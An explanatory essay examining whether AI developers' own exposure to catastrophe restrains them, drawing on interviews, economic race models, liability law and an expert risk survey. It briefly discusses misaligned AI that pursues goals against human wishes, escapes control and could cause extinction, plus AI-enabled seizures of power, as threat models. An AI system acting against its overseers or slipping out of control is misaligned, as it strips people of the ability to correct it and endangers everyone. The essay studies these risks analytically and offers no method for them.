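# AI Catastrophes That Would Spare or Enrich Developers, and the Limits of the Shared-Fate Argument

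## What is the shared-fate argument, and what does it assume?

The shared-fate argument is that the people who build advanced AI have reason to prevent an AI catastrophe because it would harm them along with everyone else. It usually comes up when someone asks why companies would keep building a technology that some of their own leaders think might kill everybody. One answer is that they wouldn't, or at least not carelessly, because the developers and their families would die too.

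*Developers* here means the founders, executives, investors and staff of the companies that build the most capable AI. Their interests don't always coincide. A *catastrophe* is very large harm to many people, whether or not it threatens human extinction. In economics, an *externality* is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. *Exposure* is the loss a developer would personally suffer in a given catastrophe, in health, money, legal liability or standing.

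The shared-fate argument treats the danger from AI like the danger a bus driver faces on a mountain bend. Taking the bend too fast could send the bus into the ravine with the driver in it, so the driver has high exposure to that accident and reason to slow down even without a rule. Passing too close to a cyclist is different, because the cyclist may die while the driver will probably be unhurt. Most of that danger is an externality, so the law gives the driver some exposure through fines and prison.

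### How people have put it

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave an early version of the argument in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), published by the research group AI Impacts. According to the group's summary, he thought the institutions that develop AI would probably take care because they would lose as much from human extinction as anybody else.

The shared-fate argument was a small part of Shah's case for optimism. His main reason for hope was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in a way that ended humanity. Researchers would notice the small failures, but they might patch only the symptoms and redeploy the systems. Their shared stake in survival gives them a motive to fix the underlying fault instead. That motive would help little without the early warnings. If AI went from below human level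 to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at perhaps 70 per cent, though he said he endorsed that number even less than his others.

Shah's interviewers asked whether competition would push companies to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah disagreed with the comparison that people who expect this often make with mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters the other by being able to destroy it. A nuclear arsenal is useful because it threatens the other side, but if AI destroys people, "that affects you too", so nobody gains a threat by building it. He then considered a harder case, in which the United States and China both believe that whoever gets there first "just wins the universe". This worried him a bit, but he thought extinction would still be worse than losing, and he expected both countries to take significantly fewer risks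 for that reason. He also doubted that there was a point at which one side would win the race, since better AI would shift the balance of power gradually.

Nuclear war would also kill people on both sides, so Shah needs a narrower distinction than "it affects you too". A missile goes where its owner aims it, unlike an AI system with goals of its own. An AI that obeyed its owner and harmed only the owner's rivals would be much more like the missile.

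At Shah's request, a note in the transcript limits the interview to *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue goals humans do not share. In the comments under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a LessWrong post about the interview, Wei Dai asked whether he was including a future dominated by the goals of a small group of humans. "I was not including those risks," Shah answered. He described the excluded case as one in which N groups of people have different values, AI can help only M of the N, and the values of those M groups dominate the future. Developers could easily be among the M. His much-quoted 90 per cent has the same limit. It is his rough estimate of the chance that AI will not cause extinction by working against humanity, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. He said that on another day he might have answered 80 or 95.

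Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub (2023), before a June debate on whether AI threatens human existence, he called AI safety an engineering problem like turbojet safety, which nobody could have solved in 1930, before there was a turbojet to work on. He argued that superhuman AI will not just emerge, but that people have to build it step by step, with the means to turn it off, and that if they find they can't make it safe, "we're just not going to build it."

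This argument relies more on customers than on builders' fear of death. LeCun said that people won't want dangerous machines, so nobody has an incentive to make them except someone with bad intentions, and he counted on the well-meaning majority having more powerful AI than such people. This works for turbojets because the people a bad engine would kill are the people who buy the tickets. It is much less reassuring for a machine that is safe for its buyer but dangerous to strangers. LeCun's other example was the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which governments and engineers gave up as too dangerous. Customer demand doesn't explain that example well, because radiation and the spread of nuclear material threaten bystanders as much as owners, so somebody had to care about the bystanders. He also called the chatbots of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that their underlying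 design would disappear by 2028, but so far companies have kept scaling up that design.

### Ignorance or externality?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded an AI start-up, stated the argument in its most economic form in a forum comment of 24 June 2024. He was answering a passage in Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a donor guide from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. According to the guide, AI companies stand to collect enormous profits while society bears the costs, much as chemical companies pollute rivers and large banks endanger the financial system when they fail.

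Barnett thought this was wrong. He argued that if AI poses an existential risk, developers bear that risk along with everyone else, so it is unclear why rational and fully informed developers would race dangerously. He thought the main problem was that nobody can easily predict what deploying AI widely will do over decades, so developers may act unwisely out of ignorance.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Barnett suggested a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, if the problem is a large externality, and research into how AI is likely to unfold if the problem is ignorance. A tax won't show anyone what an AI system will do, and research won't change the conduct of a company that already knows and doesn't mind.

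But a single danger can involve both, as in the guide's example of the bank. When a large bank fails, its shareholders lose their money, yet they bear so little of the total loss that governments don't leave the matter to their prudence. A developer facing extinction is in much the same position, with a real reason for care that is tiny compared with everything at stake. Barnett shows that this reason exists, but whether it outweighs the gains from going ahead depends on the size of each. When a reader raised this with Shah after the 2019 interview, he agreed that those involved would attend to existential risk far less than they should, and said this was exactly why he worked on the problem.

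### The premises

For the argument to restrain a particular developer, four things have to be true of that person at once:

1. The catastrophe would hurt them.
2. They believe that it would.
3. Their choice affects whether it happens.
4. They care more about the loss than about what they would gain by going ahead.

An engineer who resigns changes little if the company carries on, and a company that stops may change little if its rivals carry on. Elon Musk, who had once warned that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", said in June 2025 that he was now building it because he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and he would rather take part than watch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that superhuman AI would kill everyone, quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also describe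 an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger, but whose staying away would leave the risk about the same, while joining brings a six- or seven-figure salary.

A less dramatic version of the same difficulty arises inside each company, where an executive's wish to survive may not determine what ships. Shah's later remarks illustrate this without contradicting what he said in 2019. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, a 2023 podcast interview, he listed the fact that planes don't crash among his reasons for mild optimism, but warned that knowing how to make AI safe is not enough if a company's management picks the wrong methods or can't apply them. By 4 December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him again for 80,000 Hours, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the board). Speaking for himself and not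 for Google, he said catastrophic misalignment was plausible but not what he expected by default. He advised outsiders to model AI companies as "apathetic" or, more exactly, as well motivated but able to do only a few things at a time. A model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and a change that improves safety can upset any of the others. His own team only advises, and Google's chief executive can overrule its recommendations. He looked to outside auditors for accountability because they would not have insiders' biases.

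Most people would surely care more about the loss, but not quite all. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who fell out with Musk over whether humans deserve preference over digital minds, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AI succeeded us. Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

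### Why people build what might kill them

Yudkowsky and Soares see only a little truth in the cynical explanation that developers expect to die anyway and might as well get rich first. They think people more often fail to take in a danger that is quite real for them. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the same lead he insisted was safe. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and smoked. Fisher is a doubtful example, since he died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39 per cent more often than other people. Taken at face value, that figure puts the chance that tobacco caused his cancer at a little over one in four. Midgley's case is enough to show that inventors can be sincerely wrong about their own exposure.

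AI is a stranger case because several of its leaders don't deny the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI researchers have grown used to numbers that would horrify other engineers, that start-up founders tend to be optimists, and that a person can say the world may end without deeply expecting it. They also argue that people who in 2015 really expected superhuman AI to be lethal did not start AI labs, which left the field to people who had convinced themselves it would be all right.

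Much of this is guesswork about other people's minds, as the two of them admit, and they write as committed opponents of the whole enterprise. Their diagnosis isn't needed to explain a developer who, like Shah, has weighed the arguments and found them unconvincing. Some evidence also suggests that beliefs respond to events. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk, and Shah recalled that when it asked what had changed their minds about safety, nearly every answer was an advance in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4. He thinks the biggest obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree AI is going to take over, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to resolve that disagreement.

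That is close to Barnett's position, and it is reasonable for misaligned AI that would kill everyone. Developers who are shown that a system will kill them will hold back out of self-interest. But this remedy works only if the evidence shows that developers would die too. It might instead show an epidemic that people with money and good doctors would mostly survive, or a collapse in wages that made AI companies' shares more valuable. A developer who fully understood such a catastrophe would have less to fear from it than one who didn't. This leaves open what follows when the first premise is false and the people who decide would escape the harm or profit from it.

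## How much must developers stand to lose before it restrains them?

Fear of a catastrophe restrains a developer only if it outweighs what the developer hopes to gain. Suppose deploying an AI system brings a developer a gain B if no catastrophe follows and a loss L if one does, while holding back brings neither. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected result of deploying is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive whenever p is below B/(B + L), so a developer who cares only about their own gains and losses will deploy at any risk below that limit.

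Suppose B is 1 and L is 20, so the catastrophe would be twenty times as bad for the developer as success would be good. The limit is then 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. If a remote, well-stocked shelter cuts the developer's loss to 2, the limit rises to 33 per cent. The shelter is a *buffer*, meaning anything the developer can get through wealth or position that reduces its exposure.

The *exposure ratio* is a developer's personal loss divided by the average person's loss. It is 1 if they suffer equally, near 0 if the developer escapes, and negative if the developer gains. (The measure is new here and does not come from the literature.)

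| Who decides | Gain | Loss | Exposure ratio | Highest risk they accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Developer with no buffer | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Developer with a shelter | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Developer who loses nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | Anything short of certainty |
| Developer who gains 5 from the catastrophe | 1 | −5 | −0.25 | No limit |

Even when the catastrophe is extinction, the best case for the shared-fate argument, the developer with no buffer accepts nearly ten times as much risk as the citizen. Both would lose the same amount, but the developer has ten times as much to gain. To be as cautious as the citizen, the developer would need to stand to lose 200, an exposure ratio of 10.

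Nobody knows the true values of B and L, but the formula can also be used to work out, from the risk somebody accepts, how large the loss would have to be relative to the gain to justify that limit. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said he would not proceed if the chance that an atomic bomb would vaporise the earth was more than about three in a million. That is the limit for someone who thinks the catastrophe is over 300,000 times as bad as success is good. Polborn thinks such precision was unrealistic, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model, and suggests that 1 per cent might have been more realistic. At 1 per cent the multiple falls to 99. At the 10 to 25 per cent that Amodei has given for AI, it falls to between 9 and 3. Amodei's figure covers AI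 as a whole, though, not the risk Anthropic adds, and a developer might accept a large total risk because others will create most of it anyway.

### Costs that fall on others, or come late

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people can have reason to deploy a system they know might end humanity, even if they badly want humanity to survive. Most of the harm of extinction falls on others, so a person who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is good for society.

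In one of her examples, someone must either deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call the project off. They believe that models will become an existential threat at some size, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that this one is. Calling it off would do huge damage to their career, and they value the future of humanity less than ten times as much as their career. By the formula, they would accept a risk of at least 9 per cent, so they would readily deploy the model. To stop at 1 per cent, they would have to value humanity 99 times as much as their career. The loss in this example already includes their concern for humanity, without which they would hesitate even less.

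Grace also points out that in many scenarios the harm arrives decades after the developer's gain. To someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a loss of 20 twenty years away counts as about 7.5 today, so the limit rises from 4.8 to 12 per cent.

Her other point, about coordination, is that stepping aside prevents very little of the risk if other people will take it anyway. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a developer takes part and 9 per cent if they don't. A developer with a loss of 20 would refuse a 10 per cent risk if the choice were theirs alone. But when others will go ahead regardless, they can expect to lose 1.1 by taking part and 1.8 by abstaining, so they take part.

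### When a rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this to its limit, with two players racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, D each player's loss if it is not, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

- for going first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
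- for coming second, SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when going first has a higher expected payoff than coming second. Both payoffs include the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, so it cancels. The player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), and increasing D does not change this threshold.

Suppose AGI costs 1 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each player loses 20 if it is unsafe. The winner takes the whole prize. Each player will deploy once the prize is worth 1.25, even though deploying brings an expected loss until the prize reaches 6.25. At a prize of 3, the first player to deploy can expect to lose 2.6 and the second to lose 4, so both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 6.25 the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

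This result is a serious problem for the shared-fate argument because it means the size of a developer's loss doesn't affect the timing of a race like this one. The timing depends only on how much more the developer would lose by causing the catastrophe than if a rival caused it. With extinction, that difference is zero. If winning the race also brought better protection, the developer would lose less by causing the catastrophe itself, which would favour haste.

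Tan also doubts that smaller disasters would stop the race, which is a problem for Shah, whose optimism depended on people learning from small failures. A disaster that raises everyone's estimate of D changes nothing, since D cancels out. It can even make matters worse when each player believes its own system is safer. Suppose a player puts its own risk at 10 per cent and its rival's at 20. Deploying first then seems to reduce its expected loss by 2, twice the cost of deploying, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who have all justified joining the race by the danger of leaving it to others.

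A warning could still help under Tan's formula. If a disaster taught both players that the chance of a safe system was 40 per cent rather than 80, they would wait until the prize was worth 2.5. But they would wait because the prize was less certain, not because they were more afraid.

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which Shah doubts, but D cancels whatever share the runner-up gets. Giving the runner-up a share only makes the players less eager. If the runner-up got a quarter of the prize, they would again wait for a value of 2.5.

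The result depends much more on the assumption that waiting does nothing to lower the total risk. The comparison assumes that if the first player steps back, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. But in the same model, safety improves with research time. Suppose that one player's waiting lets the rival take longer too, and the risk halves to 10 per cent. At a prize of 3, waiting then has an expected loss of 2, while going first still has an expected loss of 2.6, so the player waits. A worse catastrophe now strengthens the case for waiting, so shared fate starts to restrain developers again.

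### Races that can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which waiting has this benefit. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the leader pauses, safety research can catch up, which ends the risk.

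When the risk is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable, with the leader stopping to let safety catch up. In between, either can happen. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing more likely. Secrecy makes it less likely, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The question became practical in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support.

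The firms in this model care only about profit, so they hold back without any concern for humanity or fear of death. That is encouraging, but only for disasters that would put the firms out of business. If a disaster would kill a great many people but leave profits intact, the firms would have no reason to count it as a risk, and they would race.

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) contains a model with a similar lesson for governments. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and both suffer a shared loss if either accelerates. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gets 10 and the other gets 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Accelerating then raises its expected payoff by 2, before counting the shared loss. If that loss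 is below 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If it is above 2, neither country gains by accelerating while the other holds back.

Mutual racing is stable too. Once one country has accelerated, the other bears the shared loss whatever it does, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in Tan's model, which starts from a race already under way. The two models therefore differ less on incentives than on whether anyone still has the chance to hold back first. Abraham and colleagues stress that restraint requires each side to be able to verify what the other is doing. They also assume that both countries bear the same loss, and acknowledge that a country better able to push the risk on to others might choose differently. They consider it plausible that a country could do well by coming second and learning from the first.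 In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, rivals who begin by sabotaging each other may find grounds for cooperation once the model includes the accumulated risk to everyone's existence.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives the same limit for two rivals as for a lone developer. Each would rather pause, provided the other does too, once the risk of doom exceeds B/(B + L), where B is the benefit of winning and L is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause agreement becomes feasible at a 10 per cent risk, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent. Buffers against the loss raise this threshold. If shelters cut each developer's loss to twice the benefit of winning, neither would want a mutual pause until the risk reached 33 per cent.

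A reader of the post argued that, for an individual, building superhuman AI quickly might be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't take this into account, but that the heads of AI companies may well do so. If they do, B could be as large as L, and the limit would be 50 per cent.

### The least cautious competitor

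The rivals so far have been alike, but Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, models rivals who differ. Each player decides how tightly to restrain a technology. Looser restraints make it more competitive, but past some unknown point they let it destroy everyone, and whether that happens depends only on the loosest restraints any player chooses. A player who is more careful than the least careful one becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. So all the players end up with the same restraints, at a level that depends entirely on whoever most wants to win relative to their fear of catastrophe.

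In Polborn's numerical example, every player considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. With two players, and a contest that gives the stronger technology a moderate advantage, the chance of catastrophe under his formula is 6.7 per cent. If the advantage is very large, the chance is 42 per cent. These are the best stable outcomes, and complete recklessness by everyone is always stable as well. The risk is highest with two players. With ten, the figures fall to 2.6 and 21 per cent, because a player who cuts safety slightly is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

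If one of the two players has a buffer that removes nine-tenths of its loss, the chance of catastrophe in the contest with the moderate advantage rises from 6.7 to 33 per cent. The other player is as exposed as before but has to match the protected player's recklessness or fall behind. One well-protected competitor can therefore undo the restraint of all the others, so the average exposure of AI developers is the wrong thing to look at.

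In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe choices moved a player forward one step and unsafe choices one and a half, but unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and the player who took it bore all of it. Volunteers facing 90 per cent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and when they were behind rather than ahead. A setback in a laboratory game is a poor stand-in for death or ruin, but the results suggest that raising a developer's exposure from high to very high may do little to restrain it while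 a rival is pulling ahead.

### Making developers pay

When a catastrophe would not hurt a developer enough to restrain it, the law can add to its loss by making it pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. The last $70,000 has no effect on that person's behaviour, because they could never pay it. Likewise, a power company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe. If an AI company stands to gain 1 and has assets of 5, liability deters it only when the chance of catastrophe is above 17 per cent, whether the harm would be 10 or 10,000.

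Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover harm it would otherwise never have to pay for. Governments could make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, the company may take less care than it would without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds the same weakness and notes that minimum asset requirements can shut out poorer firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell's earlier paper also considers safety regulation, shareholder liability, and criminal penalties. Criminal penalties have the advantage that executives fear prison even when their company could pay little.

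An AI catastrophe could cause far more damage than its developer could pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) frames the practical question as whether the leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, roughly what insurers could cover, and treats existential risks as plainly uninsurable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to award extra damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe that might have happened. This seems promising because the company would still be in business and able to pay. The same work also discusses having the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Victims would get more, but companies that had held back would also have to contribute, so the shared payment would give them little reason to hold back.

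Tan proposes that a developer put a large sum in advance into a catastrophe bond or an account held by an independent custodian, and forfeit it for deploying AGI without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Because the penalty falls only on the player who deploys, it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a sum of 2D would align the race with the players' joint interests. In the earlier example, 2D is 40, and neither player would deploy until the prize was worth 11.25.

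Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters the world would survive. The deposit, 2D, also counts only the two racers' losses, D each. If the racers were companies and D were only what their owners and staff would lose, the deposit could be far too small, and it would be zero for a catastrophe that did them no harm.

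Tan's other remedy is to share the prize through a *windfall clause*, an agreement to pass on part of the profits from AGI. In the example, promising the runner-up 44 per cent would delay deployment as much as the deposit of 40 would, and at 50 per cent neither player would have any reason to go first. It is hard to see who would enforce such a promise against a winner as dominant as Tan assumes. If the promise did hold, each player could stop worrying about the other and weigh the prize against its own expected loss, just as a lone developer would. That would restrain developers who would die in the catastrophe, but it would do little to restrain those who expected to escape it, since they would expect to lose almost nothing.

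## Which AI catastrophes would reach developers, and which would not?

Whether developers would escape an AI catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. A developer's exposure ratio could be 1 if AI wiped out humanity, but negative if AI put half of all office workers out of a job.

The table below shows whether each catastrophe would reach developers through their bodies, their money, the law or their standing with other people. "Early" means at about the same time as the first victims, and "late" means after others had suffered, perhaps for years. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. A seizure of power means an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group takes power illegitimately and relies on AI instead of human supporters. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as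 AI replaces human participation.

| Catastrophe | How it would reach developers | When | Could wealth soften it? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through loss of control | Body | Early | No | An AI that killed everyone would kill its makers |
| Engineered pandemic | Body, law, standing | Early | Partly | Anyone can catch the disease, but money buys isolation and better care |
| Infrastructure attack | Money, law; body in a long outage | Early | Largely | Generators and stores help at home, but AI companies need power and networks |
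| Mass unemployment | Mainly standing | Late | Yes | Owners of AI gain from replacing workers unless taxes, unrest or lost customers take the gain away |
| Seizure of power | Every route for the losers, perhaps none for the winners | Early | Not reliably | Being on the winning side protects people better than money does |
| Gradual disempowerment | Money, standing | Late | For a time | Shareholders keep some influence after workers have lost theirs |
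| Decay of public information | Standing, law | Late | Mostly | Rich people can pay for reliable advice, but they share a government with everyone else |

These are judgements about how each catastrophe would probably unfold, and people disagree about several of them. Only extinction would physically harm every developer at once, whatever they owned. A severe pandemic comes closest.

The law and concern for reputation restrain developers less than it seems, because both work only if other people trace the harm to the developer and can still act on it. After a pandemic, investigators might never learn which AI model the attackers had used. After a coup, the winners would control the courts. With mass unemployment, there may be no grounds to sue, since selling a tool that does somebody's job is legal.

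### Why lists of AI risks don't settle this

Lists of AI risks usually sort them by cause rather than by who would be harmed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) divides them into malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Malicious use includes both bioterrorism, which might kill a developer, and the concentration of power, which could put a developer in charge.

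Critch and Russell, in *TASRA* (2023), instead sort AI risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. One of their categories, wilful indifference, comes close to describing an externality, since it covers creators who knowingly let an AI system do widespread damage as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. But the category depends on what the creators knew and wanted, not on whether the damage would reach them. A company can be indifferent to a danger that would ruin it too, or unaware of one that would hurt only other people.

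Sorting risks by cause or accountability makes sense for preventing harm or assigning blame, but it doesn't show who would suffer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. Under malicious use, it covers both biological weapons and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

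A company has a financial incentive to spend too little on preventing those images. The customer who makes one gets what they wanted, and the person in it may never have dealt with the company. A better filter costs money and annoys some paying users, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. The victim's injury remains an externality unless a court, a regulator or a public outcry makes it costly for the company. The harm is hard to assess because, as Bengio and colleagues find, there is limited systematic data on how common and how severe such abuse is. They also note that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

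Several AI developers report that in 2025 they voluntarily added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The shared-fate argument could explain this, but so could fear of lawsuits or horror at the thought of helping someone start an epidemic.

### Who the experts thought was vulnerable

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who would suffer. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Only nine gave a leading AI company as their employer, so nearly all the people judging developers' vulnerability were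 outsiders.

The experts considered 24 risks, though each person rated only the ones they knew about. They scored how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and the affected public typically scored 4 or 5. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attributed to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation rather than the direct harms that the public would suffer. On that reading, developers are exposed mainly to harms that depend on other people taking action. Suppliers of computing power and data scored only 2 for most risks. The exceptions included weapons and cyberattacks, as one would expect of businesses that run data centres.

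These scores can't give an exposure ratio, since a 4 doesn't mean twice the loss of a 2. They also describe organisations, not individuals, and a fine that cripples a company might barely affect a founder who had already sold some shares. The experts agreed less about middling scores, reaching consensus in 14 per cent of the cases where the typical answer was "moderately vulnerable", compared with 81 per cent of those where it was "extremely vulnerable".

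The order nearly reversed when the experts scored responsibility for dealing with the risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for almost every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the affected public scored 2 or 3. Responsibility here combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a part in causing the harm. One expert pointed out that developers choose a model's design and default settings. Another, writing about discrimination, disagreed, comparing a general-purpose model to a knife and arguing that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will end up making blunt knives.

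The people who can prevent a harm are often not the ones who suffer it. Airline passengers are more vulnerable to a badly designed plane than its engineers are, and patients are more vulnerable to a drug's side effects than its manufacturer is. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability push companies to protect the people at risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that the equivalents for AI are missing or just emerging, so developers face little outside pressure to act.

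### How much of the danger would spare developers?

For each risk, the experts also divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They divided the points twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

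Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The figure was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 for the centralisation of power and 12.8 for false information. For AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, it was about 17 per cent. The experts therefore thought that concentrated power, which might benefit developers, was about as likely to cause a catastrophe as the misaligned AI that the shared-fate argument is usually about. (The margin of error for concentrated power runs from 12 to 25 per cent, so it would be a mistake to rank one above the other.)

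Precautions reduced every figure, but five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Developers could profit from two of them, centralised power and inequality with unemployment. One expert called centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The figures with precautions allow a rough comparison between catastrophes that would reach developers and those that would mostly spare them. The figure for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study. The figure for loss of human agency is a minimum, based on the finding that every risk kept at least a 5 per cent chance even with precautions.

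| Risk in the study | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Closest type of catastrophe | Would it reach developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | Loss of control | Yes, at its worst |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Pandemic or infrastructure attack | Partly |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Mass unemployment | Mostly not |
| Centralisation of power | 11% | Seizure of power | Not the winners |
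| Loss of human agency | 5% or more | Gradual disempowerment | Late |
| False information | 7% | Decay of public information | Mostly not |

The last four risks, which would spare many developers or reach them late, account for 34 of the total of 55, or 62 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks account for 22 per cent, and AI pursuing its own goals for 16 per cent. The 62 per cent falls to 42 per cent if concentrated power is counted among the risks that would partly reach developers, since many of them might be on the losing side.

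The table omits two of the study's most severe risks. The first, dangerous capabilities, at 12 per cent, could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it doesn't fit any one row. Counting it entirely as a danger to developers would reduce the 62 per cent to 51. The second, competition between developers, is more a cause of other catastrophes than a catastrophe itself. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

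None of these totals is the probability that something will go wrong. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures into one, because the risks overlap and may affect each other. For instance, a group that used cyberattacks to seize power could count under two headings. The overlap also distorts the shares, so they are only a rough guide.

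The experts' answers also don't show what kind of harm they had in mind. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, the experts had to rate each risk by the worst of ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. One expert might have called a cyberattack catastrophic because it would kill a million people, and another because it would cost $100 billion. Developers might well die in the first attack, but they might lose very little money in the second.

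The five-year limit probably also understates the risk of gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. The experts were AI risk specialists rating their own subjects, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

The shares above measure how likely catastrophes are, and their biggest omission is how bad those catastrophes would be. Catastrophic harm on the study's scale begins at roughly $100 billion, which is what two million people would lose if each lost a year's pay of $50,000. The scale would give that loss the same rating as human extinction.

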